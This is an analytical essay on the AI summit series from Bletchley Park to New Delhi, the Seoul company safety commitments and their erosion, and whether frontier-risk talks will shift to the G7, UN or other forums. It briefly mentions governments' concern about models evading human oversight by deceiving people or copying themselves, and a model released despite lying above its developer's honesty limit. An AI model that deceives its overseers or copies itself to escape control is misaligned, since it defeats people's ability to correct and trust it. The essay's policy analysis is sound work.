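# Whether AI safety talks move to other forums when AI summits become trade fairs

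## What were the AI summits for, and which other forums deal with AI?

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, companies and researchers discuss artificial intelligence. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and Geneva is to host the next in June 2027. The summits began as talks about severe risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The risks were that such a model might help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or that its developers might lose control of it. By the Paris and New Delhi summits, many observers were calling the meetings trade fairs, and one prediction was that serious safety talks would move to the G7, the United Nations or the World Economic Forum in Davos.

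### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first summit. Its purpose, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI". The delegates were worried about how fast AI was advancing. Tino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, took part and described the mood a week later in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023). The computing power used to train AI systems had grown 55 million-fold in a decade, and a new generation of models, with perhaps ten times the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, might arrive within a year. One industry delegate thought that between 2025 and 2030 systems might start to behave in ways people would struggle to control.

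The meeting was small, with some 100 to 150 people. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union sent representatives, including the United States, China, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. The heads of the main AI companies also came, as did some researchers and a few civil society groups. Journalists could not enter the roundtables. On the second day, a smaller group met behind closed doors. It included Sunak, US Vice President Kamala Harris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the company heads. According to Cuéllar, they discussed how to define the point at which a model becomes dangerous, how to deal with China, and how governments could verify that others were keeping their word.

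All the countries present signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", with most concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to each develop their own policies against them. They also said that companies building frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The Declaration contains no deadlines or numbers and assigns nobody to check compliance. It was valuable because the United States and China both signed it, agreeing in writing that the danger was real.

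The signatories promised to work on frontier risks "through existing international fora" as well as through future summits. The summits were therefore never the only forum for the subject, even on paper, and a G7 or UN initiative on AI safety after 2023 is not by itself a sign that anyone had given up on them.

At the meeting, Britain and the United States also each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The hosts commissioned a scientific assessment that became the International AI Safety Report, and South Korea and France agreed to hold the next two summits. The meeting also produced a deal on testing new models before their release, though accounts differ on who joined it. Cuéllar counted all twenty-eight governments. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo that drew on a workshop with the summits'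 organisers, attributes the statement on testing to the smaller leaders' group alone, which is probably right. The deal started poorly. In late April 2024, according to a Politico story cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, three of the four developers that had agreed to open their models to the British institute had not yet done so.

In an open letter, more than 100 trade unions and civil society organisations called the summit a "missed opportunity". They objected that it focused on speculative future risks while AI was already doing harm, that it shut out workers, and that big technology firms dominated it. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* also reports that Julian David, head of the trade association techUK, was pleased with the meeting, and with China's presence in particular, but warned that the summits would fall short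 if they turned into a twice-yearly "showpiece".

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024 and invited the same countries. Leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second. The hosts had already widened the agenda from safety to include innovation and inclusivity, but it still covered severe risk. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) records that, in the ministers' statement, countries recognised the danger of models able "to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves.

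China took part in the ministers' day but is not among the signatories of the leaders' Seoul Declaration. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, says China declined to sign. However, the leaders' session brought together the same small group as the second day at Bletchley, so China may not have attended.

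Seoul is remembered for what the companies promised. Sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, xAI and China's Zhipu. Four more joined later. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, is more exacting than most documents of its kind. Each company was to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the summit in France, which gave it about nine months. In the framework the company would

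- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
- describe how it would keep its models below those thresholds;
- lay down what it would do if a model reached one.

The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could reduce the risk.

The text also lets companies retreat from their commitments. A company's approach "may evolve in the future", provided the company explains the change publicly. Companies may also withhold commercially sensitive details. No outside body was responsible for deciding whether a company had complied.

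*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, cites a civil society tracker which found that, after the February 2025 deadline, six of the sixteen companies had fully met the commitments, four had met them in part and six had fallen short. Some caught up later, including xAI, which had first published a draft made up largely of placeholders and followed it with a fuller version six months late. By December 2025, ten of the original sixteen had published a framework, going by the list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower, while Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing that counted as one. Of the four companies that joined later, Magic and Nvidia had published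 frameworks, but the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax had not. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026, two years after the Seoul summit, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Ten of the sixteen kept the promise, including every leading American developer, which is a fairly good result given that nobody could enforce it. The deadline probably helped. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that more than half of the frameworks then in existence were announced in 2025. However, new laws were also pushing companies to publish frameworks that year.

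However, the published frameworks scored low in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria modelled on older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers said low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they also found the wording too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. On the promise to stop, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development.

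Numerical limits in safety frameworks did not always stop companies from releasing models that exceeded them. Gallagher describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* how xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, xAI released a model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

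The promise to stop has fared worst. Anthropic, which had the strictest framework, dropped its core commitment to pause in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original framework, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that a model lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them would mean slowing down while competitors carried on. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns on catastrophic risk and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out. Mistral told Axios that the institute's index penalises companies that release their models openly. These are fair objections to the grades,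 but not to the simpler findings, such as whether a company has published a framework or deleted a sentence from it, which anyone can check.

It is hard to say whether such a deletion breaks the Seoul commitments. A company that drops its pause and publicly explains why can argue that it has done what the clause on evolving approaches requires. The problem is that a voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce, so the company that made it also decides what it means.

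A binding commitment is one that others can hold the promiser to. Between states that normally means a treaty, and neither summit produced one. For companies it means a law, such as California's SB 53, which obliges large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A promise described as "morally binding", as in the headline of Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), is still voluntary. Binding rules can also be lenient. SB 53 leaves most of a framework's contents to the company, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic met the law with a separate document that is thinner than its voluntary policy. Voluntary promises can still lead to regulation. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the Seoul commitments in the UK government's *Historic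 first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. Some regulation did follow, as lawmakers in California, New York and Brussels built on the frameworks companies were already writing.

### How the series works

Most international summits belong to an organisation. States sign a treaty that sets up a secretariat, which then convenes the meetings, as with the annual UN climate conferences. The AI summits, as Velasco and colleagues observe, began as meetings with no organisation behind them. They have no founding agreement, fixed membership or permanent staff. A new country hosts each time, chosen without a set procedure. The host decides whom to invite and what to discuss, and the participants' agreements are not binding.

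This looseness explains much of the summits' early success. A head of government who hosts a summit has a strong reason to make it produce something, and Britain could bring together companies and Chinese officials without needing permission from a membership. Velasco and colleagues credit the flexible format with attracting senior politicians and giving safety teams more influence inside the companies. They also saw a risk that later hosts might not know or care about advanced AI, as the first hosts happened to. No rule stops a host from focusing on investment or jobs instead, and there is no secretariat to remind participants of what was promised at the last summit. Their memo, written just before the Paris summit, recommended a small standing team, an agenda planned over several years, and a separate track for advanced AI with a core group of countries. They noted that France was expecting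 more than 90 countries, compared with 28 at Bletchley.

### The other forums

In *The AI Summit Series*, Velasco lists half a dozen other high-level events each year that compete for the same ministers and chief executives. Velasco argues that the summits were the only major forum to focus mainly on the most capable systems, and doubts that the companies' Seoul commitments could have come from a meeting organized around states. The four bodies most often mentioned as alternatives had all taken up AI in some form before November 2023.

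The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. A different member holds the presidency each year and sets the agenda. The group has no treaty or secretariat, so its decisions are political statements that all members have agreed to. Under Japan's presidency, it started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and released a code of conduct for AI developers days before the Bletchley summit.

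Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly and can propose agenda items. The Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, except on the UN's own budget and internal affairs, but they carry weight because nearly every country is a member. The Assembly passed its first resolution devoted to AI in March 2024, after other parts of the UN had already begun work on the subject. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the secretary-general appointed an expert advisory body on AI shortly before the Bletchley summit.

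The ITU, also part of the UN system, has 194 member states. It also admits companies and universities as members, but they cannot vote on treaties. Governments set its programme at a conference every four years. The ITU can amend binding treaties on radio frequencies, but most of its output is technical standards, which are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. Since 2017 it has run AI for Good, a conference and exhibition in Geneva on using AI for development.

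The World Economic Forum is a private foundation near Geneva whose members are around a thousand large companies. Its leadership sets the programme for the annual meeting in Davos and invites heads of government to join the executives. It can publish reports and start partnerships, but it cannot make decisions on behalf of states. It launched an AI Governance Alliance of companies, governments and researchers in June 2023, five months before the Bletchley Park summit.

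## Did the summits become trade fairs?

The prediction that safety talks will move elsewhere assumes that the summits became trade fairs: commerce grew, safety got less attention, and commerce pushed safety out. Commerce clearly grew. Safety got less space in the official texts, though people at the summits kept discussing it. It is much less clear that dealmaking caused the decline in attention to safety. The cause matters because whatever pushed safety off the summits' agenda could also push it off the agenda of the G7 or the UN.

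### The four summits side by side

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the Carnegie Endowment's Indian branch, counts the references to AI safety in each summit's declaration. The number falls from fifteen at Bletchley Park to none in New Delhi.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
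| Official name | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Agenda | Severe risks from frontier AI | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Five themes, one of them trusted AI | Seven working groups, one of them on safe and trusted AI |
| Attendance | 100 to 150 people; 28 countries and the EU | Same countries invited | Participants from over 100 countries | 300,000 to 600,000 people; about 118 countries |
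| Investment announced | No comparable total | No comparable total | €109 billion for France | Over $200 billion for India |
| References to safety in the declaration | 15 | 14 | 6 | 0 |

Word counts are a crude measure, since governments can mention safety often without promising anything. Of the six references in Paris, two are the word "safe" in lists of adjectives and one is in the name of the Bletchley summit. But the substance of the statements also moved away from safety. At Bletchley Park, governments warned of catastrophic harm from frontier models. In Paris, the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", which covers problems such as disinformation. In New Delhi, they agreed that it was important to understand AI's "potential security aspects".

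### Paris, February 2025

France held its summit, co-chaired with India, on 10 and 11 February 2025, after two days of scientific sessions. A November 2025 report by the French Court of Auditors, available on the government site Vie publique, lists the summit's five themes as AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trusted AI, and global governance.

The best-known figure is the €109 billion of investment in French AI that President Emmanuel Macron announced. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, calls this a French commitment, which makes it sound like public money. The auditors describe it as private investment over the coming years, mostly for data centres. Stargardter, reporting for Reuters, lists some of the pledges behind it. Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, planned to invest €20 billion, and financing from the United Arab Emirates could reach €50 billion.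 If it does, the two will make up almost two thirds of the total. The list also includes €1.2 billion that Amazon had pledged at a different event nine months earlier. The European Commission's president also used the summit to announce €50 billion of public funding for AI infrastructure, and companies promised another €150 billion over five years, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025).

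The auditors, who judged the summit a success, mention that it gave France a chance to promote its AI industry. Transformer, an online publication that takes severe AI risks seriously, blames the summit's failure on this promotion in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. It complains of "endless promotions" of Mistral and other French start-ups, while the organisers moved the International AI Safety Report to a side event. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction".

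The companies' safety frameworks were also due by the Paris summit, so it would have been the obvious place to check them. In the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories commended the earlier summits and merely noted the companies' commitments. They did not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, called this "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Trade unions had used the same phrase about Bletchley Park, for the opposite reason. The summit also produced several other texts, including a declaration on keeping AI-enabled weapons under human control, which is a serious subject but a different one from the dangers of frontier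 models that the series had started with.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement, apparently for different reasons. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions of national security. Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate reason, but Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that he was there to discuss opportunity, not safety.

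China was one of the signatories. The Élysée's first list has 58 state entries, but Estonia appears twice, so 57 states had signed that day, including the Vatican. The list also includes international bodies, a consumer group and the AI company Hugging Face. A later count from Climate Action gives 61 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's summit came with an exhibition, the India AI Impact Expo, which ran from 16 to 21 February. It filled ten arenas and more than 70,000 square metres, with thirteen national and regional pavilions, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026). The French pavilion alone had 29 companies. Singh and colleagues put the number of exhibitors at over 300. The organisers expelled one exhibitor, an Indian university, for passing off a Chinese-made robot dog as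 an Indian invention.

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000, and Singh and colleagues put it at about 600,000. Neither explains whether someone who came on three days counts once or three times. Both figures must consist mostly of visitors to the exhibition, which was open to the public on several days, so they can't be compared with the figure for Bletchley Park. The number of countries is a better guide to the diplomatic side. Singh and colleagues record delegations from more than 100 countries, with 22 heads of state or government, and The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) reports that about 118 countries took part.

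India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, suggests that Indian conglomerates account for much of this. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani Group pledged $100 billion by 2035. The two pledges total $210 billion, but if the companies spread the spending evenly, only a little over $50 billion would fall within the minister's two years. His figure either includes money from well into the 2030s or depends on many other deals. Vaishnaw also gave a higher figure, over $250 billion for infrastructure alone, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). Nobody can yet know how much of this promised money will arrive.

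American AI companies also came to do business. OpenAI became the first customer of a new Indian data centre business, and Anthropic announced an office in Bengaluru.

People who attended or covered the summit compared it to a trade fair. Brookings, whose contributors took part, called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Nolan writes that it often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering, and that some policymakers saw it as a natural continuation of Paris. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, writes that both summits were as much trade fairs as diplomacy. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, argues that France and India each ran a trade event mainly to attract private investment. Even the Indian government's press office, the Press Information Bureau, wrote that "This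 is not a trade fair alone", which implies that it was partly one.

The programme gives some firmer evidence. Apar Gupta, who founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, analysed the summit's 793 public events in The Wire's *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026). Government bodies helped organise about 40% of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations organised another 35%, leaving about a quarter for everyone else. Company heads had their own roundtable, but trade unions and human rights groups did not. In a keyword search that Gupta calls rough, words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" were very common, while "accountability", "surveillance" and "discrimination" hardly appeared in the titles of the high-level sessions.

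Gupta's analysis is good evidence about who controlled the programme but weaker evidence about safety in the Bletchley sense, because the words Gupta lists as missing concern human rights rather than severe risk. It also shows that the state was involved in more sessions than business was, which is unusual for a trade fair. Gupta, who dislikes the Modi government's technology policy in general, thinks the event was mainly meant to promote the prime minister.

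### What governments and companies signed in New Delhi

Reported counts of the New Delhi declaration's endorsers range from 88 to 92, mostly because countries kept joining. On 21 February the government announced 88 endorsers, 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). Three days later, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 92: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

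The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the declaration, while "voluntary" appears ten times. The declaration has seven themed parts, one for each working group, on skills, social inclusion, trust, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. The part on trust has two short paragraphs, in which governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures".

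Thirteen companies also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam. There were two promises:

- to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their AI systems, so that governments can see the effects on jobs, skills and productivity;
- to test their models better in under-represented languages and cultures.

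Nolan's article calls these "a pair of safety commitments", which is generous, since they contain nothing like the Seoul promises on risk thresholds and halting development. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the commitment on languages as the first of its kind and the result of years of research and advocacy. Testing models in different languages still protects people, though from more ordinary harms, because a model that works badly in someone's language can give them wrong medical or legal information. The commitment on usage data was easier for some companies than for others, since Anthropic was already publishing such data.

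Russell was less harsh about New Delhi than about Paris. "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign", he told Nolan, and he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, complained that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome. As a campaigner, Brakel may well have had more such conversations than the average delegate. He is right that the declaration omits loss of control and child safety. On national security, it has only general remarks about secure AI.

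### The case for the wider agenda

A week before the summit opened, Abhishek Singh, one of its lead organisers, defended its agenda as "wide and comprehensive" in an interview for Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. He insisted that the safety of frontier models was still part of it, but said "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" because "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". The fear at Bletchley Park was about models that did not yet exist, so two years without the worst happening are weak evidence about severe risks. Transformer also pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned the week before that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their newest models.

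The organisers gave safety one of the seven working groups, Safe and Trusted AI, chaired by Brazil and Japan. It was meant to produce a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems and reducing bias, and a "global governance framework for AI". The declaration recognises the collection, which exists on paper as the Trusted AI Commons and could help countries that cannot afford their own AI safety institute. The declaration contains no global governance framework, and its paragraphs on trust are headed "Secure and Trusted AI" rather than "Safe and Trusted AI". Before the summit, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, worried that seven themes would dilute what Bletchley Park had started, and thought one or two would have been better.

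A stronger defence is that severe risk was never the main concern of most countries. Most governments have no frontier developers to regulate. They want to know whether they can afford the computing power, whether the models work in their languages, and what will happen to their workers. Singh and colleagues argue that spreading AI to poorer people is a legitimate aim for international cooperation in its own right, and should not have to wait for answers to the safety questions. Carnegie India advised one of the summit's working groups, so it has some stake in the result, but that does not make the argument wrong. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream discussions of AI safety had not included enough expertise from the global South. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, liked a summit that made it "credible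 to talk about happiness, welfare, and flourishing". The senior Indian official S. Krishnan said the government let in the crowds to democratise the summit and give more people a chance to hear leading thinkers.

These are good reasons to think New Delhi was a worthwhile event, but they do not show that the summits still do what Bletchley Park did. Delegates can be right to discuss farming and school lessons while none of them discusses what to do about a model that helps people build weapons.

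The organisers could also point to the signatures. The United States, which had refused the Paris statement, endorsed this one, as did China, Russia and all the other G7 countries. No earlier summit had collected as many. Brookings takes the American endorsement as a hint that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation even while it rejects global governance of AI. That may be so, but the endorsement committed Washington to little. CEPA argues that the text was designed to attract broad support, since it creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. Britain's signature is even stronger evidence of this. Britain had turned down the Paris statement partly for being too weak on national security, and a year later it signed a declaration that covered the subject even less. China signed too, but hardly any Chinese delegates attended, because the summit fell in the week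 of Chinese New Year.

### Did commerce push safety out?

A host that hopes to attract billions from AI companies has a reason not to embarrass them by asking about catastrophic risks. Abhishek Singh named "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world" as one of the summit's three main goals. According to Perrigo, the heads of the big AI companies were "in dealmaking mode" and spent most of their speeches praising India's potential.

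But the same speeches contained warnings. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and spoke of the danger of a global totalitarian regime. Yoshua Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) in New Delhi, where Britain's AI minister had written in the foreword of hoping to see it showcased. Several civil society groups ran sessions on testing and safety. So people could still talk about risk at the trade fair, but governments left the subject out of their declaration.

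The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), circulated on 10 February, six days before the exhibition opened, is almost identical to the final declaration and already lacks the words "safety" and "risk". The mood in the halls and the deals that companies signed that week therefore cannot have shaped the draft, though India's commercial aims may have done so from the start.

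Politics explains at least as much. Shortly before Paris, the new Trump administration had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety. The European Union was also changing course, and Macron told the summit that Europe would simplify its rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world". DFRLab attributes the turn towards competition largely to these changes of leadership and to governments' wish for economic growth. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, attributes it to a mixture of technological, commercial and political forces, and dates the first signs to Seoul, where the hosts added innovation to the agenda. That was eight months before Trump took office, so the American election cannot be the only cause. The companies still made their safety commitments in Seoul, which makes it the best counterexample to the idea that business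 and safety cannot share a summit.

The hosts' own opinions probably mattered as well. Bouverot thought existential risk was science fiction, and Abhishek Singh thought the fears of 2023 had not come true. Organisers who believe this will give safety less room even if they have nothing to sell, and will feel freer to fill the space with exhibitors. On this reading, governments had become less worried about AI and more eager to profit from it, which caused both the growth of commerce and the decline of safety. None of the accounts of the two summits describes an organiser dropping a safety item to protect a deal, although this would be hard to see from outside.

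If governments' priorities were the main cause, changing the venue will not do much by itself. The United States, France and Britain would bring the same priorities to a G7 meeting as they brought to Paris.

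## Why would safety talks move elsewhere, and how could one tell?

Several writers have argued that talks on severe AI risks need a different forum from the summits. None of them appears to have set out in full the argument that the talks will actually move. Reconstructed from what they did write, it has four steps:

1. Governments and companies still want to discuss severe risks with one another.
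2. The summits no longer give them a place to do it.
3. Other forums exist that have the right members.
4. Governments and companies therefore take the matter there.

### Who has argued for a move

RUSI, a British defence think tank, published two articles on the question after the Paris summit. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that safety needed separate channels and that steering the next summit back to it would be a mistake, because a meeting about everything would produce watered-down results on every topic. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to start with joint British and American testing of models, which allies could join later. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet preferred to keep the summits but split them into two tracks, and to set up a new forum if that failed.

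The New Delhi summit prompted two more suggestions, one for smaller forums and one for a larger one. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that solutions would come from small expert or regional gatherings, whose results larger meetings could adopt later. Konstantinos Komaitis, in DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), looked to the largest forum, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to turn the summit's principles into shared norms. In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) also proposed the G20, a group of large economies. Britain could use its G20 presidency to seek guardrails against loss of control over AI, provided the United States and China took part.

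Nearly all of this is advice, which people often ignore, and none of these writers names Davos. The best evidence for the G7 is that in June 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led alliance on AI rules at a closed lunch with G7 leaders. The lunch produced nothing binding, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026).

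The range of suggested forums is a problem for the prediction that safety talks will move. If everyone saw one forum as the obvious successor, people would go there simply because they expected others to. By December 2026, no forum had that status.

### Do the steps hold?

The demand in step one is real among companies and experts. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that Amodei has called for developers to slow the pace at the frontier so that safety research can catch up, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Demand is less clear among governments. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions ahead of the Global Dialogue. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI) first,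 while most other groups put safety first. Since governments set the agenda in most forums, this weakens the step considerably, though a few governments with frontier developers could still want safety talks among themselves.

Step two has the most support. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls in a RUSI article that people in Paris who wanted to discuss the companies' safety frameworks did so in hotels around the city, at sessions they had hastily organised themselves. In a sense the talks did move, but only within Paris.

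Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, who attended all four summits, argues in the podcast *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026) that discussing crops, jobs and public services in New Delhi did not dilute the safety agenda. He says the rest of the world will only join an agenda that includes its own concerns. This may be right over ten years, but it is less help to officials who need to discuss a dangerous model next month. Cuéllar also says that people still do not take loss of control seriously enough.

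Step three is weaker than it looks because each alternative forum lacks something the Bletchley Park summit had. Bletchley brought American and Chinese officials together with the heads of the main developers, in a meeting small enough for frank talk. The G7 does not include China. The UN includes nearly every country, which makes it a poor place to discuss secrets. Lucia Velasco, who studies the summits at Oxford, asked in Transformer what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country at the opposite end of AI development. Davos attracts the right people, but the World Economic Forum, which runs it, cannot make decisions for states.

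Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth does not follow. A government that cannot discuss a risk at the summits might regulate it at home, raise it directly with Beijing or Washington, or drop the subject. The conclusion also requires that another international forum offers something these options do not, and that someone is willing to lead the move there.

### What theories of international institutions predict

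Political scientists have studied such moves for more than twenty years, mostly in trade and environmental policy. Kal Raustiala and David Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), looked at who owns seeds and the genes in them. The UN's food agency, the biodiversity convention, a treaty on plant breeders' rights and the trade system all had rules on the question. Raustiala and Victor called a set of overlapping bodies like this, with none in charge of the others, a regime complex. Negotiators in a regime complex have to work around what the neighbouring bodies have already decided. AI governance fits this description, and did before the summits changed. Four months before the Paris summit, Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, described "a complex web of competing initiatives".

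When several bodies could handle the same issue, governments can forum shop by choosing the one most likely to give the result they want. In *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (2007), Marc Busch argues that they also consider where a ruling will be most useful later. For example, when the United States objected to the way Canada protected its magazines, it could have complained under the North American trade agreement or at the World Trade Organization (WTO). It chose the WTO, where a ruling sets a precedent for disputes with every other member. Some governments prefer not to file a complaint at all, because the precedent might later count against them. A country with frontier AI developers may likewise prefer no forum, because any forum that can set rules for its rivals can also set rules for its own companies.

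Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier, in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009), distinguish shopping for a single favourable decision from regime shifting, in which states move an issue to change the rules in the long run. In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), Julia Morse and Robert Keohane describe two options for a coalition that is unhappy with an existing body. It can take the issue to another existing body with a different mandate or voting rules, which they call regime shifting, or set up a rival, which they call competitive regime creation. Germany and its partners set up a rival in 2009, the International Renewable Energy Agency, because they thought the established energy agency neglected renewables.

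Moving AI safety talks to the G7 or the UN would be regime shifting, while founding a new club of AI powers would be competitive creation. Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal argue in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013) that governments usually try the easier options first and found a new body only when existing ones cannot do the job. Campos and Touzet recommend roughly that order for AI in their RUSI article.

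Every version of the theory needs a dissatisfied coalition, and it is hard to find one for AI safety. Campos and Touzet hoped in 2025 for a British and European "AI risk management bloc", partly because Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement. A year later Britain signed a weaker text in New Delhi. The most powerful state has little reason to build a coalition itself. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that scattered institutions suit powerful states, which can choose a forum for each issue and leave when they dislike the result. Weaker states, they argued, struggle to build alliances across so many meetings.

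### How patents moved to the trade system

Talks on patents and copyright are the best-known example of a successful move to another forum. Until the 1980s they took place mainly in the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency where each country has one vote. Developing countries had a majority there and wanted looser patent rules, so that local firms could make protected products more cheaply. A conference to revise the main patent treaty opened in 1980 and broke up in 1984 without agreement. WIPO also had no effective way to enforce its existing treaties.

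American companies, led by Pfizer and IBM, pressed their government to bring intellectual property into the world trade talks, and the round that began in 1986 included it. In those talks the United States could offer access to its market or threaten to close it, as it showed in 1988 when it put tariffs on Brazilian goods in a dispute over drug patents. The talks produced the TRIPS agreement of 1994, which requires WTO members to protect patents for twenty years. A country that wins a dispute under the agreement can impose trade sanctions if the loser does not comply.

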